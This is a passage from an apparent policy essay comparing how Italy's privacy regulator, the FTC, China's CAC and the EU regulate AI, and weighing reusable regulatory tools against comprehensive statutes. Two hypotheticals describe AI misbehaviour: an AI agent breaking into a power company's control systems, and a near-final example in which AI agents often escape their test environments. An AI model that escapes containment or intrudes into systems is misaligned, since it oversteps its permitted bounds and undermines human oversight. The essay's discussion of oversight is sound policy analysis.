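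The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's privacy authority when its work affects people in several countries. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had formally opened its case. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

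The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before that date, and that it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected this distinction because a judge would have to study the nature of each violation to find out which authority was competent, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same case. Other national authorities had already handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

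The court's reading lets companies change regulators in the middle of a case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports a critique by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who emphasise that the court never considered whether OpenAI had obeyed the law. The Garante's slowness also contributed to the outcome, because the fine would have survived this objection if the agency had imposed it before Ireland took over.

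The temporary ban is in a stronger position than the fine. The court noted that the GDPR still lets any authority concerned take provisional measures when people urgently need protection. The Garante could therefore act quickly against a dangerous new feature of ChatGPT, but would normally have to leave the final penalty to Ireland's regulator.

### DeepSeek and companies without a European office

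When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, the Garante asked its developers what data they collected. They replied that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls this limit on processing "definitive", but the Garante kept its investigation open.

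DeepSeek had left the Italian app stores, but its website still worked, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, took the working website as proof that the companies behind DeepSeek were serving Italians. They had no representative in the EU and stored users' data in China. They do not appear to have made changes that satisfied the agency.

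DeepSeek responded differently to another Italian agency, the competition authority AGCM, which opened a consumer-law case over the company's warnings about false answers. DeepSeek answered the authority's questions in September 2025, and the authority later accepted the company's commitments and closed the case. DeepSeek may have cooperated because adding a clearer warning is much easier than moving data out of China.

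The Rome ruling doesn't help DeepSeek, which has no European office and so no lead authority. The Garante can keep acting against such companies, but it has little power over them. In 2025 it also provisionally banned Clothoff, an app run from the British Virgin Islands that makes fake nude images, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The Garante could do this before the AI Act had its own ban on such apps, because a person's face is personal data.

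| Product | Ban | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2023; suspended that June | €5 million, April 2025 | Luka's court challenge apparently still pending |
| ChatGPT | March 2023; suspended that April | €15 million, November 2024 | Annulled in March 2026; no reversal reported |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | None | Ban still in place in March 2026, with no reported end |
| Clothoff | 2025 | None reported | No reported end to the provisional ban |
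| Character.AI | None | €158,000, July 2026 | No annulment reported |

The ruling could matter for Replika. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. If a court accepted that, it might ask why the Dutch authority had not led the case. Character.AI is also a companion service, and its fine also concerned age checks, PYMNTS reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) lists failure to appoint an EU representative among the violations, which suggests that Character.AI had no EU office that could have moved the case elsewhere.

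### Few decisions, and late ones

Privacy authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026, none had published a final decision about its launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Now that the court has annulled the Italian decision, no European penalty for how OpenAI launched ChatGPT remains in force.

Negotiation has achieved more than fines have. In June 2024 Ireland's authority got Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the same authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Such agreements can change a product quickly, but they leave other companies unsure what the law requires.

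Both agencies also have much other work. In 2025 the Garante answered 4,288 complaints and 145,846 reports on matters from telemarketing to hospital records, and carried out 130 inspections. It can reuse its orders against AI companies, but it still has to investigate each case.

An agency that waits for a violation acts after some of the harm has occurred, but the delay varies widely. The Garante stopped DeepSeek within days of its sudden rise in popularity, while the FTC's OkCupid settlement came 12 years after the photos were shared.

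### Checking that a model is gone

Suppose a company trained a face recognition model on a million photos, including 50,000 that it should have deleted. Deleting those photos from its servers doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Under an order like Everalbum's, the company must also delete the model and train a new one on the remaining photos, if it has permission to use them.

An inspector can confirm that the model's files are no longer on the main server, but ruling out a copy on an engineer's laptop or at a customer's office is much harder. The company may also have used the old model to label new photos and trained a second model on those labels. The forbidden photos would then have influenced the second model even though it was never trained on them, and an inspector would be unlikely to detect this by testing it. In practice the agency relies heavily on the company's own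 statement, as it did with Clarifai, backed by the threat of penalties for lying.

The Garante's conditions for Replika were easier to verify because officials could register and try to get around the age check. They found gaps even though Luka had reported full compliance.

Deletion also becomes a harsher remedy as models grow. Everalbum could reasonably retrain a face recognition model, but retraining a leading chatbot could be very expensive, even if the illegal data made up a tiny share of the total. The FTC has apparently never ordered a company to delete a large general-purpose model. If only a small amount of data was misused, the penalty would far exceed that data's value, and the company would have a strong reason to fight the order in court.

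### Harms the older laws miss

Privacy and consumer protection laws fit AI best when the harm involves a false promise or misused personal data, and less well when a company tells the truth, handles data lawfully and still sells something harmful. The Garante was concerned about what Replika said to vulnerable people, and cited reports of self-harm linked to the app. But most of its findings were about the legal basis for using data, the privacy policy and age checks, because the GDPR regulates those areas in detail.

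Luka could translate its privacy policy into Italian, close every gap in its age check and still design a companion that makes lonely adults dependent on it. The AI Act's disclosure duty for chatbots would not prevent this. The FTC could call such a design unfair, but it would have to show that the design caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by its benefits. That is hard to prove when many users say they enjoy the product.

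Some dangers are even further from consumer and privacy law. If an AI agent breaks into a power company's control systems, its developer may not have deceived any customer or misused anyone's personal data. The FTC could act if the developer had falsely advertised the agent as secure, and the Garante could act if the break-in exposed personal data. Otherwise, neither agency would have an obvious case, however serious the damage.

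## Reusable tools and comprehensive statutes compared

Officials in China, Europe and the United States, including those who wrote comprehensive statutes, all reused older law when a new kind of AI appeared. The table lists what they reused, what the older rules did not cover, and whether a legislature had to pass new legislation.

| Case | Concept | Tool | Capacity | Gap in the older rules | New statute? |
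|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in China | Power to sway public opinion | Registry, security assessment, labels | Officials who had handled earlier filings, though probably not the drafters | Accuracy, training data | No |
| AI companions in China | User growth and new technology as triggers for an assessment | Registry, security assessment, labels | Unclear; another bureau probably wrote the rules | Emotional dependence | No |
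| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | Conformity assessment, product inspections | Existing testing organisations; new authorities came late | Models without a single purpose | Yes |
| Colorado | Unlawful discrimination | Consumer protection enforcement | Existing staff and 0.4 of a new post | Telling people about the AI | Yes, then a replacement |
| Frontier laws in three states | Computing thresholds | Safety frameworks, incident reports | New York can draw on its financial regulator | Catastrophic risk from a model | Yes, in each state |
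| FDA | Intended use | Review before sale | Experienced reviewers | Software that changes after sale | Yes, a short amendment |
| FTC | Unfairness and deception | Consent orders, deletion | Existing investigators | Harm that is hard to prove unfair or deceptive | No |
| Garante | Personal data | Emergency bans, fines | Staff who handled both Replika and ChatGPT | Dependence, and dangers unrelated to data | No |

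In four of the eight cases, agencies relied on a broad existing law instead of a new statute. The entries on capacity are the least certain because most of them record which staff were available, not how much they had learned. Reused phrases and procedures are easier to verify, since anyone can find them by comparing two texts.

### 258 days in China, 976 in the EU

The two approaches seem to differ most clearly in how quickly their rules take effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and the EU's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

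China: 31 (December 2022) + 212 (January to July 2023) + 15 = 258 days

EU: 31 + 365 (2023) + 366 (2024) + 212 (January to July 2025) + 2 = 976 days

The EU took 718 days longer than China, or almost four times as long, but this compares a Chinese agency rule with an EU statute. China's legislature still has not passed an AI law about four years after ChatGPT's release, so the EU is ahead on statutes.

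The result also depends on which law one counts. The GDPR applied to ChatGPT on the day it was released, and Italy's Garante used that law to block the chatbot 120 days later. China's deepfake rules applied to chatbots 41 days after the release. Europe's delay could therefore be between zero and 976 days.

The two sets of duties also differ. The Chinese measures mainly make companies control what their chatbots produce. Some of the extra time in Europe went into subjects those measures barely address, such as large-scale dangers from the model itself. The count stops when the duties begin, which in Europe was before they could be enforced. The European Commission could not enforce the duties on models until 2 August 2026, 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release, whereas Chinese companies were already waiting for officials to approve their chatbots in 2023.

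The two governments also did not work independently. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the debate on the AI Act, but the Act progressed so slowly that they had to go ahead without a foreign model. They said being first made the work harder.

### Coverage, cost, enforceability and durability

The AI Act has the widest coverage on paper. It deals with hiring, credit, policing and general-purpose models in one law, while none of the CAC's AI rules focuses on software that ranks job applicants. The difference is smaller in practice for now, because the EU's duties on hiring software don't start until December 2027.

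Nobody has comparable figures for the cost of compliance, but it probably depends more on how many companies a rule covers than on whether the rule belongs to a narrow or a broad law. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required developers of the most advanced models to report safety tests and security measures to the US Commerce Department. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. A duty on every business that uses AI in hiring would cost far more in total, even if each business had little to do.

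How easily a rule can be enforced depends heavily on what officials have to check. The CAC can look for a missing label, and the Garante's staff could try to get past Replika's age check. Officials need much more expertise to judge whether a frontier developer has assessed its risks properly, under either a short state law or the AI Act. So far, the CAC, the FTC and the Garante have made companies change products, while the EU's AI Office has only begun asking model providers questions.

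Broad powers have lasted longest. The FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices dates from 1938, and the FDA still works under its 1976 device law. Narrow laws can age badly. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. The 1938 ban lasted because it is vague and leaves the details to later cases. The AI Act is much more detailed, so the ban's long life is weak evidence that the Act will last as long.

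### The case for reusable tools

Sheehan's argument about "regulatory scaffolding" is based on the structure of China's rules, not their political content. A ministry can reuse a standard disclosure procedure, such as the registry, in each new regulation and adjust the questions. Each round of filings also brings officials into contact with companies. The officials learn what they do not understand and can then train their staff or hire people who do. A government that waited for a complete law would miss years of this practice.

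Sheehan saw reusable tools as compatible with comprehensive statutes. He expected the narrow rules to prepare China for a national AI law and thought the registry would be particularly useful for drafting it.

Pi and colleagues argue that even if the registry's individual records are poor, together they can reveal which kinds of AI are spreading and where companies are building them. They also point to proposals to link registers with incident reports, so that investigators could trace a harm to a particular system. But regulators don't automatically reuse what they learn. Britain made its register mandatory for central government without changing much about its scope or its questions.

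Scholars of public administration have a more general theory of learning by regulation, called experimentalism. Sabel and Zeitlin define it by four features:

- central and local bodies set provisional goals and ways to measure progress
- local bodies have broad discretion over how to pursue the goals
- they report regularly and compare their results with those of others using different methods
- everyone periodically revises the goals, measures and procedures in response

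*Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* argues that this works well where people are uncertain about both the problem and its solution, which describes AI regulation fairly well. However, none of the eight cases has all four features. The CAC revises its rules often but doesn't publish comparisons of how they worked. American states could compare results, but three of them copied the same template and California keeps its incident reports secret.

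Uncertainty also gives regulators a reason to focus on particular uses. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell therefore prefers rules for specific uses and ways to compensate people when something goes wrong. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly predicts that regulation will depend less on one exhaustive statute than on instruments that work together, such as documentation, testing standards and incident reports.

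### How rarely agencies revise their rules

The case for reusable tools depends on agencies going back to improve them. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that did this, mostly in health, safety and the environment. A programme counted only if it committed in advance to reviewing a policy and gathered new evidence for the review.

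They found 32 initiatives that supposedly revised existing rules, but discarded more than half because they could not confirm that these had taken place or had changed anything substantial. Six of the discarded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Several other agencies had changed rules without collecting evidence about their effects, or had collected evidence without using it. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

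Only five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme was the most developed. Its reviews of soot and dust shifted attention from visible black smoke to particles under 10 micrometres across, and then to particles under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. Even in this programme, the Environmental Protection Agency missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits.

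Agencies had understandable reasons to avoid planned reviews of their rules. It's harder to make a company obey a rule that might soon disappear, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they had barely enough resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. When agencies did plan revisions, someone outside the agency had usually required them to.

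The survey is old and covers one country, but the problem has continued. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, report that reviews of old rules had progressed slowly even though every president since the 1970s had called for them. They blame this partly on assigning reviews to institutions that don't suit the review's goal, which might be to keep a rule relevant, improve it or learn from it.

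The CAC revises its rules more often than most of these agencies did, but some of its revisions look like changes without learning, especially the hurried April 2023 draft on chatbots.

### The case for comprehensive statutes

A statute can give people rights that an agency can't easily remove. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that a national strategy can pay for AI programmes without giving anyone an enforceable right. Narrow rules can grant such rights. China's recommendation rules, for example, entitle users to an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. But the CAC and its co-signatories could replace those rules without a legislature's approval, and the agency's low rank in Chinese law limits the fines the rules can set.

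Broad coverage protects people before officials notice a particular problem. China added a clause about delivery riders' work after a magazine investigation caused an outcry. The Garante could act against Replika as soon as it read about the app, because the GDPR already covered any company that processed personal data. A comprehensive AI law could let regulators act as quickly on harms unrelated to data.

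Companies also benefit from knowing the rules in advance. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of learning under the AI Act, argues that even adaptive regulation should aim to give developers, officials and auditors legal certainty, though no law can remove all uncertainty beforehand. A comprehensive statute at least collects most of the duties in one place. Even so, the AI Act has not been fully predictable, since the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties six days before they were due to begin.

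Democratic authority is a stronger argument for comprehensive statutes. Rules about who may use AI to refuse a loan or reject a job applicant involve choices between people's interests that technical expertise can't settle. Elected legislators can debate those choices in public, and they answer to voters. An agency can consult widely, as the CAC did on chatbots, but voters can't remove its officials.

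Statutes also give some protection from reversal. AI companies did not object to the basic idea of the Commerce Department's reporting rule, according to Winter and Bullock, but the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Two FTC commissioners were enough to cancel the Rytr order. A statute offers little protection when the legislature itself changes course. Colorado's legislators undid much of their own law before anyone enforced it, though they had to do so by a recorded vote.

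### Tools that keep their first purpose

One objection to reuse is that a tool designed for one aim can be a poor fit in a field where that aim doesn't belong. Sheehan describes information control as the overriding goal of China's first AI rules. Services are still usually required to register because they can influence opinion or mobilise people, and companies filing large models must still submit lists of blocked keywords. Officials who check a chatbot's political answers may learn little about whether it gives safe medical advice.

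Sheehan replies that governments can use the same tools for very different ends, from controlling speech to democratic oversight of automated decisions. China itself provides some support for this. The registry's forms include questions for delivery platforms about how they evaluate decisions about workers, and the companion rules dropped the public-opinion test for security assessments. The FTC likewise first ordered companies to delete wrongly obtained data and later used deletion against careless use of face recognition.

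The objection remains serious for China because the same agency runs the registry and censors the internet. But it also applies to broader laws. The EU had similar trouble with the concept of intended purpose, which it took from product-safety law.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Society can learn from a mistake only if people survive it and can repair the damage. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that policymakers must prepare for rare, society-wide disasters from AI as well as present problems such as biased lending. Howell, by contrast, accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Accepting harm is reasonable when a chatbot gets a date wrong, but much less reasonable when it helps someone make a biological weapon.

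Suppose a company could release a powerful system now or test it for another year, and waiting would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits. The system has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and if it does, the test has a 50% chance of finding it.

| | Damage if the flaw exists | Expected damage without the test | Expected saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can withdraw the system | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
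| Nobody can stop the damage | $500 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The test is worth the delay only if officials can't withdraw the system in time, in which case it saves two and a half times what it costs. In practice, nobody knows how likely officials are to withdraw it in time, and people who disagree about that probability will reach different conclusions from the same calculation.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a fuller version of this problem, in which several sectors can adopt a risky new technology while society learns how dangerous it is. The best course is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies that don't bear all the damage will not choose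 the best pace on their own.

Winter and Bullock take the danger seriously but doubt that it justifies strict rules now. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the long-term risk if authoritarian states continued the research, and powerful AI might itself prevent a war or pandemic. These are better arguments against stopping research than against testing a model before release. Winter and Bullock also want governments to build expertise early, since hiring specialists and setting up secure testing takes years.

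The objection is therefore strongest against waiting for a failure before acting. It doesn't show that a law has to be comprehensive. The American frontier laws are narrow and concentrate on catastrophes, while the EU's first proposal was comprehensive but had no duties for dangerous general-purpose models. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) takes a similar view. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, but also recommends that governments identify extreme risks separately and use scenarios to plan for them in advance.

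### Layers of rules and small companies

Each new narrow rule gives companies more to read, and small companies have fewer people to read it. The developer of a Chinese companion app, for instance, has to follow four sets of AI rules. A large share of Chinese registrants have only one algorithm, which Pi and colleagues take as a sign that most registrants are small. Companies with one algorithm avoid the repeated filings that large platforms complain about, but they still have to work out which rules apply to them.

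Frequent changes add to the cost. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies may prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps changing, because they can at least plan around it. This would help explain why businesses seldom campaign for regular reviews, even of rules they dislike.

Comprehensive laws have the same difficulty with small companies, as the EU found with its AI literacy duty. Size-based exemptions can help under either approach, but a revenue threshold like the one in the American frontier laws can miss a smaller developer's dangerous model.

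A single statute would still help a small company if it merged overlapping procedures, but not if it were added to the existing rules.

### The broad laws underneath

Reusable tools largely depend on comprehensive legislation, and may look independent of it only because the legislation came earlier. The CAC's rules rest on national laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The FTC's deletion orders depend on powers it gained in 1938, and the Garante could not have blocked any chatbot without the GDPR. It is therefore misleading to treat narrow rules and broad laws as direct alternatives.

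But legislators wrote all of those broad laws for problems wider than AI, and most predate today's chatbots by years. They show that an agency needs general powers before it can react quickly, but not that it needs a long list of AI-specific duties. The FDA also had broad powers, and it still needed Congress to let companies make significant planned changes without a new application.

The older, broad laws also limit what agencies can do. The CAC can't write new rules on liability between companies, and the Garante has to approach emotional dependence through privacy policies and age checks. An agency can't solve a problem that falls outside the broad law by writing another narrow rule.

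### Other explanations for the differences

Political systems explain some of the gap in speed. The CAC can issue a rule without parliamentary approval, whereas the AI Act needed agreement between the European Parliament and national governments. But China's legislature has also been slow, and the Garante, a regulator in a democracy, acted within months. Speed seems to depend more on whether an agency already had the necessary powers than on the type of government.

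Sheehan also found more debate behind China's AI rules than outsiders usually expect. Xi Jinping set broad goals but did not appear to direct the details, and scholars could argue fairly freely because the subject was technical and interests were not yet entrenched. If those were the reasons, drafting may slow as ministries and companies acquire more to defend.

Courts also affect the comparison. The Garante lost its €15 million fine against OpenAI because a judge decided that another country's regulator should have handled the case. European and American agencies have to expect such challenges, so careful definitions are worth the time they take. The CAC can move faster with vague terms, but a company that disagrees with it has less protection. A short delay can therefore partly reflect weak legal safeguards.

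Agencies also start with different powers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, the CAC can create only small fines, and the FDA can keep a device off the market. If FDA rules work better than FTC orders, this may be because the FDA reviews products before they go on sale, regardless of what either agency has learned.

The choice of cases may also favour reusable tools. Researchers study China's registry because officials keep reusing it, while a procedure that an agency tried once and quietly dropped attracts much less attention. The FDA's failed precertification pilot is unusual because the agency wrote a detailed report on it.

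Including other countries would also complicate the comparison. Prabhakar and colleagues compare national AI policies as collections of laws, guidance, budgets and institutions, because a country's best-known law can be a poor guide to the rest. South Korea combines a comprehensive AI statute with support for industry. Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for companies. Britain depends mainly on its existing regulators. Prabhakar and colleagues chose these countries to show a range of approaches, and they warn that the selection can't establish how common each approach is. Their scores also measure what policies provide on paper rather than what they achieve.

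### A short law with tools that agencies can update

A mixed design would put the lasting choices in a short statute and leave the technical details to an agency. The statute would set out people's rights, the agency's powers, the maximum fines and the right to appeal. The agency would set thresholds, forms and tests. China's Nanjing draft follows this plan. The FDA's change control plans are a small working example, since Congress authorised them in a brief amendment and the agency explained the details in guidance.

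The $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why the division matters. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock point out that California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, while an agency could have updated its own definition much faster.

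However, when an agency can change who must comply, small companies are less certain whether the law will apply to them. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. Giving an agency this power also takes important decisions away from elected legislators, which can raise constitutional problems in the United States. Winter and Bullock would limit the agency's authority and keep it under the supervision of Congress and the White House.

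They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met. For instance, a law could require strict security for any model that passes a set test of its ability to attack computer networks. Companies would know the condition in advance, and nobody would have to predict when a model would meet it. It is hard, though, to design a test that companies can't evade and that still measures the right danger two years later.

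The survey by McCray and colleagues suggests two further features. All five programmes they found separated the people who studied the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. In aviation, Congress made the accident investigators independent of the transport department in 1975, after a controversy over failed cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft. The programmes also needed money for research, because scientists have little reason to study a rule that nobody plans to reconsider.

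Suppose a short law requires AI developers to report serious incidents and lets an agency define "serious". At first, the agency counts only incidents that injure people. An independent board spends a year reading the reports, along with accounts from outside researchers, and publishes its finding that AI agents often escape their test environments without hurting anyone. The agency then has to either add such escapes to the definition, giving companies six months to prepare, or explain why it won't. The legislature doesn't need to pass a new law, but it can overrule the agency.

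This would come close to what *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind California's SB 53, calls "evidence-generating policy". The final version of the report also takes account of AI that companies use internally.

The drafters would have to take care that changing one part of the law didn't make other parts unworkable. The Clean Air Act contains the regular reviews that McCray and colleagues admired, but also ozone duties that stopped making sense once the standard changed. If an AI law let an agency replace a computing threshold with a test of abilities, its fines, exemptions and deadlines would need to work with either.

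A mixed design would not supply staff. A new government could also use the same flexibility to weaken the rules, since an agency that can tighten a definition in six months can loosen it just as quickly. The statute can reduce this risk by setting a minimum level of protection and requiring the agency to publish its evidence for any change, which would also give courts published evidence to review.
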